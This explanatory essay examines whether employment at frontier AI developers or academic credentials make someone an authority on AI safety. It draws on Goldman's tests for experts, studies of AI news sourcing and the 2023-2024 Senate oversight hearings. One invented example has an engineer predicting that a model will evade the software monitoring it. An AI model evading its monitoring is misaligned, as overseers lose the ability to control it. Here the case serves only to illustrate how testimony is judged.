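# Lab affiliation and academic credentials as sources of authority on AI safety

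## What lab employment and academic credentials each show

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The field covers faults in products already in use, such as false or biased answers, and the possibility that people could lose control of far more capable systems. Journalists, legislators, scientific panels and survey designers regularly need someone to explain these risks, and they tend to turn to people with a lab affiliation or to academics at universities. People with a lab affiliation work or have worked for a frontier developer (or "lab"), a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models. Academic credentials are degrees, university posts, peer-reviewed publications, citations and scientific prizes.

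People choosing which experts to rely on usually know less about the subject than the experts do. An editor on deadline cannot rerun an experiment on a language model, and a senator cannot tell from a witness's statement whether its technical premises are true. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described this as the position of a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinion on the subject firm enough to judge between them.

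For Goldman, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Someone can have a reputation as an expert without being one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, divides the possible solutions into two. A novice can try to settle the disputed question personally, which is unpromising when training gives the experts a large lead, or can try to judge how reliable the speakers are. Goldman chose the second, while *No Trespassing!* argues for abandoning the problem. Editors and committee clerks cannot abandon it, because they have to choose someone.

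### Goldman's five tests

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the speakers give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the speakers' interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge an expert's premises directly, so they must judge arguments mostly by how the exchange goes. If one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a listener has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warned against confusing this responsiveness with fluency, which coaching can produce. The test also depends on speakers being free to give their reasons, so a lab employee whose contract forbids disclosure may do badly on it despite having excellent grounds.

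Agreement often adds less than it appears to. Goldman showed why with Bayes' rule, under which a listener should revise a belief in a hypothesis H according to how much likelier the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert X would endorse H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The ratio is 2, and a listener who began at even odds should move to 67%. When expert Y endorses H as well, the listener multiplies by a further ratio:

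P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y investigated separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 2 and the listener moves to 80%. If Y goes along with X, say, nine times in ten whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 67%, even if a hundred others follow X in the same way. Colleagues who have all read the same internal memo can follow one another like this, and so can academics who trained under one supervisor.

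Goldman classed degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as appraisals by third parties, reasoning that an institution with a known reputation has examined the person and been satisfied. By that reasoning, a job at a frontier developer is itself a credential. It shows that the company's interviewers and managers thought well of the holder, much as a doctorate shows that a few examiners did.

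As evidence about interests, Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap could arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, so it does not measure dishonesty, but it does show how much findings can differ with the source of funding. Goldman thought bias was harder to spot when a whole research community shared it, for instance when everyone in a field gains funding by overstating the strength of its evidence. AI safety researchers in both universities and companies depend on other people believing that the risks are serious.

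Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five tests. A claim that only specialists can assess today may later be one that anyone can check. Few people in 2000 could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something relevant, even if the novice never learns what it is. The same would apply to dated, specific predictions about what AI models will be able to do, provided the speaker wrote them down beforehand.

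### Doing the work and discussing it

The tests rank speakers regardless of what kind of competence they have. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to take part in a field's practical work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. A review in *American Scientist* gives Collins as the model of an interactional expert because his long study of gravitational-wave physicists taught him to talk about their subject in a way that passes for expertise, though not to run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

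Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, conceded that the border between interactional and contributory expertise is blurred. Peer reviewers and committee members seem to draw mainly on interactional expertise, yet they plainly contribute to technical work. The distinction is still a useful check on both kinds of authority, because neither a lab job nor a professorship shows which kind of expertise a speaker has. A frontier developer employs lawyers, recruiters and policy staff as well as the people who train its models, and a professor of computer science may have built language models or may only have read about them.

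Collins and colleagues also separate the technical side of a public decision, which concerns facts about the world, from the political side, which concerns preferences and priorities. Relevant expertise or experience gives a person a say on technical matters, while everyone with a stake has a claim to a say on political ones. In a democracy, the political side takes priority. For example, experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk a country should accept is a political question. Neither working at a lab nor holding a doctorate gives anyone a greater say on that question.

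### Fact testimony and expert opinion

Goldman compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Eyewitness reports are fact testimony, in which the speaker tells what they saw or did and must have had access to it. Expert opinion is a judgement that goes beyond what the speaker saw and requires skill in the subject.

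American trial courts apply different rules to testimony based on personal knowledge and testimony based on specialised knowledge. Under Rule 602 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. According to the drafting committee's note, the witness must have had an opportunity to observe the fact, but does not need a diploma. Under Rule 701, an ordinary witness may give only opinions that are based on the witness's own perception and do not draw on specialised knowledge.

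Rule 702 allows a person to qualify as an expert witness by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The side that calls the expert must also show that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Rule 703 allows experts to base opinions on facts that other people supplied, so they need not have witnessed the events themselves.

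Lab employment matters mainly for fact testimony. An employee could observe how a company tested a model, what its managers knew and which warnings they set aside, at least in the employee's own part of the company. Employment can also count towards expert opinion. The committee's note on Rule 702 counts as experts not only physicians and physicists but also "skilled" witnesses, such as bankers or landowners who testify to land values, and several years of training large models would seem to be experience of that sort. But that experience bears only on whether the witness is qualified. A forecast that AI will escape human control within five years still needs sufficient data and a reliable method, which working at a lab does not by itself provide.

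Newsrooms and legislative committees do not have to follow the rules of evidence, so nobody stops a witness there from moving from what they saw to what they think. This matters most when the witness has left a frontier developer and speaks publicly on the strength of having worked there. Their account of events before they left remains useful as long as their memory is good, but their opinion of the company's current models relies on access they no longer have.

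### An invented engineer and an invented professor

Suppose an engineer who has worked at a frontier developer for three years says that the company cut its safety testing of a model from six weeks to ten days. The engineer also predicts that the company's next model will find a way around the software that monitors it within a year of release. A much-cited professor of machine learning disputes the prediction.

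The professor has no evidence about how long the testing lasted. A listener should ask whether the engineer worked on that model, and whether emails or other witnesses support the engineer's account. Goldman's tests apply to the forecast. The table scores each speaker from 0 (no support) to 2 (strong support), using details made up for illustration.

| Test | Engineer | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 1: describes an internal experiment but may not show the results | 2: sets out the reasoning in print and answers most objections |
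| Agreement | 1: nine colleagues sign a supporting letter, all having seen the same experiment | 1: two other groups reach the same view from their own tests, and a third does not |
| Appraisal by others | 1: passed a selective hiring process, and one employer vouches for the work | 2: degrees, a chair and citations from many institutions |
| Interests | 1: holds company shares that a warning might devalue, but is about to publish a book | 2: has no shares and no company grant |
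| Track record | 0: has never published a dated prediction | 0: has published sound results but no predictions |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

The professor scores higher, but the lead is less secure than it looks. Three of the professor's points come from the fact that academic work is public and the engineer's is not. If the company released the results of the internal experiment and they were as striking as the engineer said, the two scores for argument could be reversed. The professor's citations might be for work on image recognition, which would make them weak evidence about whether a model can evade monitoring. Both speakers also score zero on the test that Goldman rated most highly. If the engineer had recorded ten specific predictions about earlier models and got eight right, a sensible listener would give that more weight than the rest of the table.

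### The case for lab experience

The strongest reason to listen to lab staff is their access to models and internal data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what companies have and outsiders lack: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms that shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Before a model is released, only the developer's staff and any partners it selects can observe it.

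Public releases now give outsiders less of the information that lab employees have than they once did. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 withheld their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI point out that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims.

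Lab staff also have practical knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which safeguard failed in trials and which impressive test score came from a flaw in the test. The standard example of such knowledge in the sociology of science involves sheep farmers. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident left fallout on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, government scientists treated the problem as one of how radioactive isotopes interact with soil and vegetation. Collins and colleagues argue that this was a technical mistake, because the farmers, who had no certificates in the subject, knew things about sheep on those pastures that the scientists needed to know and didn't. On this view, an engineer without a doctorate who has spent years getting large models to work as intended is fully an expert, and a panel that leaves such people out will frame some of its questions wrongly.

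### The case for academic standing

Academics publish their work where people who want to prove it wrong can test it. If a rival group reruns an experiment and independently gets the same result, that agreement is significant evidence under Goldman's analysis, whereas agreement among colleagues at one company may not be. Listeners have to take a lab employee's account of an internal result on trust, because it doesn't give them a method for checking it as an academic paper does.

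The other argument for academic authority is independence. A professor with a secure post does not depend on a developer's share price and can publish unfavourable findings about a product without the company's permission. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives may keep companies from researching or publicising findings that could slow the adoption of their products or invite regulation. If AI research has a pattern like the one in the cancer-drug studies, the loss would consist mainly of unpublished work.

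Both advantages have limits. Peer reviewers check whether a method supports a result, so peer review offers little assurance about a professor's forecasts in a newspaper. Academics can test a commercial model only through the access its developer grants. They may also lack financial independence even if they draw no salary from a lab, as the research funding figures below show.

### A field without a licence

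Unlike medicine or law, AI safety has no licence that a listener can ask to see, no register of practitioners, and no degree that most practitioners treat as the way in. One reason is that the field is young. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that confirmed safety research at leading AI conferences rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Anyone who has worked in the field for ten years started before nearly all of that research was published, and few universities could have tested them on it.

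Much of the work also appears outside journals and conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) observe in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that the developers OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels. Strauss and colleagues trace research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, partly to essays on the online forum LessWrong. Peer review still matters to the field. In the *Whose Safety?* sample, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream AI conferences and the rest at three specialist ethics conferences. But the sample includes only accepted conference papers, so it cannot show how much safety research never went to a conference.

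Researchers who study the field have to decide for themselves who is in it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety and AI ethics, extended an existing collection of papers with work from 35 "labs" and from individuals whom an earlier survey had identified. No single qualification would have identified this group, since the labs include Anthropic and Meta, non-profits such as Redwood Research, the university-based Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

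### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of research published by AI companies and universities. They collected generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database. Because OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, the team added material from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment.

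Of these papers, 795 had university authors and 383 had company authors. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team also credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, which reduced the totals to 438 for universities and 255 for companies. By that measure, safety made up about 12% of the universities' generative AI research and about 16% of the companies'.

Across all generative AI research, the companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations, an average of 78 per paper against 22 for the universities. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities together. On safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After allowing for the papers' topics, the team still found that company papers were several times more likely to be among the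 most-cited 1%.

These citation counts measure influence among researchers, and a heavily cited paper can still be wrong. The counts are also rough. OpenAI's total is too low because the data lack the full record of its well-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The team also did not collect papers from Meta's website.

The companies' safety work concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for eight areas of risk in real use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed any of the eight. After the adjustment for authorship, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while the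 universities had 53 on each. Neither group had published anything on users' addiction to AI products or the relationships they form with them. Strauss and colleagues work for a project that presses for more corporate disclosure, and keyword searches of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant work, but gaps this wide are unlikely to come from the search terms alone. Someone who wants to know about harm to patients or voters will find little expertise in either group, and less in the companies, even though they hold the data.

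Universities now build very few of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, one to academic institutions alone and five to academic institutions working with companies. The list doesn't cover every model, because the research group Epoch AI selects entries by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Still, it suggests that hands-on experience of building leading models is now very hard to get without working for a company.

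### Dual affiliation

The same person often has both sources of authority. Dual affiliation means holding a university post and an industry role, at once or in succession. Strauss and colleagues observe that academic experts "constantly move" to corporate labs and back. Their count does not capture dual affiliation because it assigns each author to a single institution, so a professor who spends half the week at a developer is listed under only the university or the developer.

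In one study that Gnewuch and Ruas review, 59% of papers on the ethical and societal implications of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. In another, a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading research institutions had moved to industry. Their own study of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences found that the share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of their data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, so some of their citations reflect esteem from other company-funded researchers.

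*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), an analysis of AI preprints, reports that academics and industry researchers write together far less often than they would if authors paired up at random. The two groups share careers and money much more than this suggests, so a paper's title page may not show the ties that matter for Goldman's test of interests. A professor who consults for a developer may know its models from the inside and also hold its shares, and someone whom a newspaper introduces as a former OpenAI researcher may have a doctorate and many peer-reviewed papers.

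## Whom journalists quote on AI

Reporters looking for an academic to explain AI have often chosen one who also works for a company. The most detailed evidence comes from *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. It compared how often news outlets mentioned leading AI academics with how often other researchers cited them. The data end three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they describe only earlier coverage.

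### Academics in the news, 1980 to 2019

Brennen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for people who listed their field as AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks and had an academic email address. They took the 150 most-cited people in the UK and the same number in the US, then dropped one British researcher for lack of reliable data. They also excluded Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954. They then counted how often each remaining person was mentioned alongside AI keywords in 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to 14 September 2019.

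The team counted researchers as having an industry affiliation if they clearly held a paid job at a for-profit company when the team checked in 2019. Ties to small start-ups did not count. This category is wider than lab affiliation, since it would include a professor who also worked for a bank.

Across the two countries, 49 of the 299 researchers (16%) had a company job. Those 49 received 64.8% of the news mentions and 18.3% of the citations.

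| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with a company job | 20 of 149 (13.4%) | 29 of 150 (19.3%) |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Mentions of the ten most-mentioned researchers | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Mentions of the ten most-cited researchers | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Researchers with no mentions at all | 92 | 84 |

In the UK, researchers with company jobs averaged 2.83% of the mentions each (56.6 ÷ 20), and those without averaged 0.34% (43.4 ÷ 129), a ratio of about 8.4 to 1. In the US, the ratio was about 10.7 to 1, or (71.9 ÷ 29) ÷ (28.1 ÷ 121). But for researchers with company jobs, their share of citations almost exactly matched their share of the researchers.

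### Why the model gives larger multiples

Brennen and colleagues also fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model suited to counts that are low for most people and very high for a few. They used it to estimate how mentions varied with citations, years since first publication, gender, academic field and industry affiliation. Industry affiliation was associated with an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US.

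The raw ratios compare everyone who has a company job with everyone who does not, while the regression compares researchers who are alike on the other four factors. With affiliation as its only factor, the regression would have produced the raw ratios, so the increase comes entirely from adding the other four. Seniority may account for part of it. In the UK, each extra year of career was associated with about 7% more mentions. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers with company jobs had started publishing ten years later than the others. Their shorter careers would have roughly halved their mentions (1.07 to the power of 10 is about 2), and they would still have had 8.4 times as many as the others. Compared with people of equal seniority, they would have had about 17 times as many. Brennen and colleagues do not give the average career length of either group, so the study does not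 show how much of the increase seniority explains.

The multiples are also very uncertain. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. Only 20 researchers in the UK and 29 in the US held company jobs, and ten researchers in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, so one famous person can change the result substantially. If one of the 20 British researchers had a fifth of all UK mentions, removing that person would lower the raw ratio from 8.4 to 5.7. It is safe to conclude that the press mentioned researchers with company jobs many times more often, but the UK multiple of 34.6 is too precise to repeat without its range.

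The regression showed no statistically significant link between citations and mentions, although the British result came close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06). This is limited evidence against newsrooms because everyone in the sample was already among the most-cited people in the country, and citations may have helped them get noticed. Google Scholar also counts citations from every field, so a physicist who has used AI methods and written papers with a thousand co-authors can have an enormous total without being much of an authority on AI.

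### Counts of all the people quoted

The 2019 study left out anyone without an academic email address, and therefore most company staff. In an earlier project, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined all the sources in eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British outlets. They found that industry was the largest group, with 33% of the separate sources, compared with 17% for academia.

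*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) later found a much larger share of company sources in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and academics, officials, campaigners and everyone else made up the other 33%. The full report, *Selective Perspectives*, put civil society groups at 6% of those quoted.

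Barakat also argued that the newspaper's wording gave some speakers more authority than others. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". The word "outside" implies that expertise normally sits in companies rather than universities. The newspaper also tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they said, and one article attributed warnings to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any.

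A reporter may also use "outside" to tell readers that the speaker had no part in the work and gains nothing from it, which counts in the speaker's favour on Goldman's test of interests. Barakat gives examples of the labels but does not count them or test how readers understood them.

The sample is also small, covering three months of one newspaper, and Barakat's article does not give the number of stories. The work came out of an advocacy project. When the New Protagonist Network announced its *Insight Session* on the findings, it described its purpose as supporting experts who would shape public debate and policy on AI. These limits don't make the 67% wrong, but they are a reason to want an independent count.

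A larger study of German newspapers found a more even split. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, collected 905 articles that ten newspapers published between November 2022 and April 2024. They used software to find the names and then classified the speakers by hand. Of the 1,247 appearances by people who commented on language models, 30.1% were by people from for-profit companies and 29.8% by scientists. When the team counted scientists whose research appeared to depend on companies in the company group instead, the shares became 34.4% and 25.5%.

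These German reporters also featured a wider range of people than the 2019 figures suggest. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 32 times, but 83% of the individuals appeared only once.

Lüders and colleagues sorted the experts by what they could do as well as by where they worked. People who build AI systems made up about 41% of expert appearances, people who study how the systems work about 20%, and people who assess the consequences about 25%. A speaker who offered only inside information, such as a company secret, did not count as an expert, a distinction close to the one between fact testimony and expert opinion. But the team often inferred skill from employment. In their worked example, Altman qualifies as an expert on developing language models because he is associated with OpenAI. The two-to-one lead of builders over researchers therefore partly reflects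 where people worked rather than what they had shown they knew.

### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues interviewed 17 British technology journalists, whose accounts suggest that most of these patterns come from the way newsrooms work. Company press offices supply a steady stream of stories. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Many university press offices cannot match that effort. Some journalists firmly denied writing articles from press releases, while others said they did it regularly.

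Journalists under time pressure favour sources who have already proved useful. Finding a new source takes hours and may not produce a usable quotation, and several journalists at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets. One reporter said that broadcasters in particular tend to stick, perhaps for too long, with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Goldman warned novices against mistaking this kind of fluency for knowledge.

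Some journalists also admitted to reworking quotations from other outlets or from press releases, so a single interview could produce mentions in many places. When six newspapers quote the same professor, readers may therefore overestimate how many editors independently judged the professor worth hearing.

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said that companies release new models and features faster than newsrooms can examine them. She thought the coverage mainly lacked follow-up on whether the products worked and whether anyone adopted them. Without that reporting, readers have no easy way to check a speaker's track record.

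### Companies that hire prominent academics

News mentions might also lead to company jobs, rather than the other way around. Throughout the later years covered by the 2019 study, large technology companies were recruiting well-known AI academics, sometimes by offering posts that let them keep their university chairs. One British journalist told Brennen and colleagues that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". If companies hired academics who were already famous, the jobs need not explain their fame.

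The study cannot rule this out, because it recorded each person's affiliation in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980. If newspapers mentioned a professor four times a year from 2004 through 2018, and she joined a company at the end of 2013, all 60 mentions would count towards the industry total even though the move did not change her coverage. A better test would compare each researcher's yearly mentions before and after the move with those of similar researchers who stayed at a university.

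Researchers with company jobs did not have far more citations than the rest, which is evidence against one version of this explanation, that companies simply hired the most eminent scholars. Companies may still have chosen people for qualities that citation counts miss, such as leading a fashionable branch of the field or speaking well in public. One striking piece of work may also have brought a researcher both the job offer and the press coverage.

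### When the company is the news

Editors could reply that company products are the news, so company staff will appear in the stories. British coverage from 2018 supports this. Nielsen notes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of those articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A reporter covering a launch has to ask the company what it has launched, and employees are the right people to answer such questions of fact.

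The reply also weakens some of the larger figures. Brennen and colleagues counted mentions, so an article that named a company's chief scientist in passing added to the industry total even if the reporter asked somebody else to judge the work. An academic email address was enough to qualify for their sample, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, had one on his Google Scholar profile. The *New York Times* sample included a report on the dismissal of a lawsuit by X, Musk's social media company, against a group that studies online hate, where anyone from X would appear as a party to the case.

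Lüders and colleagues cite studies in which scientists were the most prominent group in news coverage of stem cells, genome sequencing and infectious diseases, while companies were more central in coverage of carbon capture. Companies seem to become more prominent in the news once a technology can make money. AI companies also build nearly all the leading models, so some of their prominence may reflect real knowledge.

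Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. In 52 of them, a quarter, every person cited had a stake in the product under discussion. Of those 52, 71% focused mainly on benefits, compared with 46% of articles that cited people both with and without a stake, and 12% of articles that cited only people without a stake or nobody.

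A reporter who is already writing about a harm will look for critics, so these differences do not prove that adding a critic changes an article's tone. Vicsek and colleagues found that university researchers were also noticeably more positive about systems they were developing themselves, so a professor's title does not guarantee a disinterested view. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves.

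The same study is one of the few to count people speaking after they had left a company. Former employees appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, current company staff in 155, and experts outside companies in 134. Of the articles with former employees, 56% focused mainly on costs, compared with 30% of those with current staff. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed as co-leader of its ethical AI team, appeared repeatedly. People who leave after a dispute are more likely to make news than people who leave for a better salary, so these articles probably overstate how critical former employees are in general.

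### Coverage of AI safety

All these counts cover AI in general, and most of the articles counted are about products, businesses or everyday uses. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted who speaks in news about AI safety specifically. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares which AI risks the media cover in different countries, not who speaks about them. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examines quoted sources in two American newspapers, but across generative AI as a whole. The closest match is Horvathova's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics that set out to identify the main voices behind the idea of AI as an existential threat in British news. It used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts use language, which is good at showing how a speaker gains authority but is not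 designed to measure each group's share of the coverage.

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The following month, people who build AI made 35% of the appearances in the German sample and people who assess its consequences made 18%. Both groups overtook ordinary users for the first time. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter may have prompted the change, though they did not test this. If they are right, a public argument about safety brought in more independent assessors, but builders still appeared about twice as often.

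The general figures may not apply to safety coverage. Product launches raise the company share, and articles about safety disputes may quote different people, including former employees and academics who rarely comment on new products. None of the samples includes articles published after spring 2024, so they can't show whom reporters quoted on later events such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

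## Who testified at the US Senate's AI oversight hearings, 2023–2024

A Senate subcommittee names its witnesses in advance and publishes their testimony, so its choice of experts is easier to examine than a newspaper's. Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican.

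| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| Principles for Regulation, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) |
| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence, September 2023 | William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
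| The Future of Journalism, January 2024 | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| Election Deepfakes, April 2024 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| Insiders' Perspectives, September 2024 | Helen Toner (Georgetown University, formerly on OpenAI's board), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face, formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (UC Berkeley, formerly Meta) |

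In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, sorting witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping passages of testimony into themes. According to Leach, industry witnesses often voiced three beliefs that senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values.

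### How many witnesses came from industry

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of 16 as coming from industry, but the study's methods section and appendix both give the total as 21 witnesses. The study does not explain the discrepancy. Leach may have written the sentence before adding the sixth hearing, because the first five come close to that figure, with ten of 17 witnesses wholly or partly from industry.

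The labels in the appendix support several totals, depending on which people count as industry.

| Rule for counting someone as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry is the only label | 8 | 38% |
| Also Marcus and Bengio, labelled both academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
| Also Mitchell, labelled AI ethics research and industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also Toner and Saunders, labelled formerly industry | 13 | 62% |
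| Also Harris, labelled academia and formerly civil society | 14 | 67% |

The last row corrects the appendix. Harris (2024) writes in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that he worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

Industry supplied more witnesses than universities under any of these rules. Only three people (Russell, Hartzog and Jarvis) have academia as their sole label, and seven have an academic label of any kind, one fewer than the smallest industry total. "Overwhelmingly" is harder to defend, because industry's total is a majority only if it includes Mitchell, and reaches two-thirds only if it includes all four witnesses from the last hearing, whom the senators had invited to criticise the companies.

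The classification of one witness can also change the balance of a whole panel. The July 2023 panel had two professors and one executive if Bengio is counted as an academic, but an industry majority if he is counted as industry. The office of Senator Blumenthal, the chairman, classified him as an academic in the title *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*.

The "tech industry" category is much wider than lab affiliation. Five of the eight witnesses in the first row came from IBM, the chip maker NVIDIA and three small companies, none of which was a frontier developer.

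### July 2023: one executive and two professors

Blumenthal called the July panel "three true experts" but introduced each of them on different grounds. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), his formal introduction of Amodei is almost entirely about Anthropic's legal form, research and AI assistant, Claude, and does not mention Amodei's education or own research. He credited Bengio with breakthroughs in neural networks and skipped the awards, saying they would take the rest of the afternoon. For Russell, he read out two degrees with their dates, a named chair and two directorships. He later referred to all three as professors, then wondered aloud whether Amodei still was one, and Amodei replied that he never had been.

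In most of his questions, Blumenthal asked the whole panel for its judgement. He asked what threatened the next election, whether countermeasures against superhuman AI were achievable, and whether companies should have to report serious failures.

Hawley put factual questions only to Amodei, asking how much of Anthropic Google owned, why nobody had publicised the deal at the time, whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine, and how Anthropic treated its contractors. Amodei agreed that reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company were broadly correct. He said he believed that more than 75% of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the US and Canada. He declined to speak for Google. An academic could not have answered these questions from personal knowledge, and even Amodei answered some only in part.

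Hawley then asked Amodei whether the US should restrict Chinese components and how an invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei said he did not have "a huge amount of knowledge" of the first subject and was not an economist. The questions were fair because he had raised the security of the chip supply in his written testimony, but running an AI company had not made him an expert on trade or war.

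Some questions of judgement went only to Russell. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked him whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. He had less to lose from that answer than Amodei would have had, which counts in Russell's favour on Goldman's test of interests. When Blackburn moved on to copyright, he said he was not an expert and recommended a colleague.

Russell also testified about his own experience, including in settings that a lab employee might not have access to. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked why researchers needed access to data from social media companies. He told her that his group had negotiated with one large platform for three years before the company withdrew. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had told him he was about the tenth person with that story. Asked about foreign competitors, he described a recent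 visit to China, where he had sat on a panel for the country's top 50 AI start-ups. He said state security was the main customer of about 40 of them.

Bengio argued for the value of academic standing when he addressed the senators. He said that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations, which made them "a very good yardstick", though not a perfect one.

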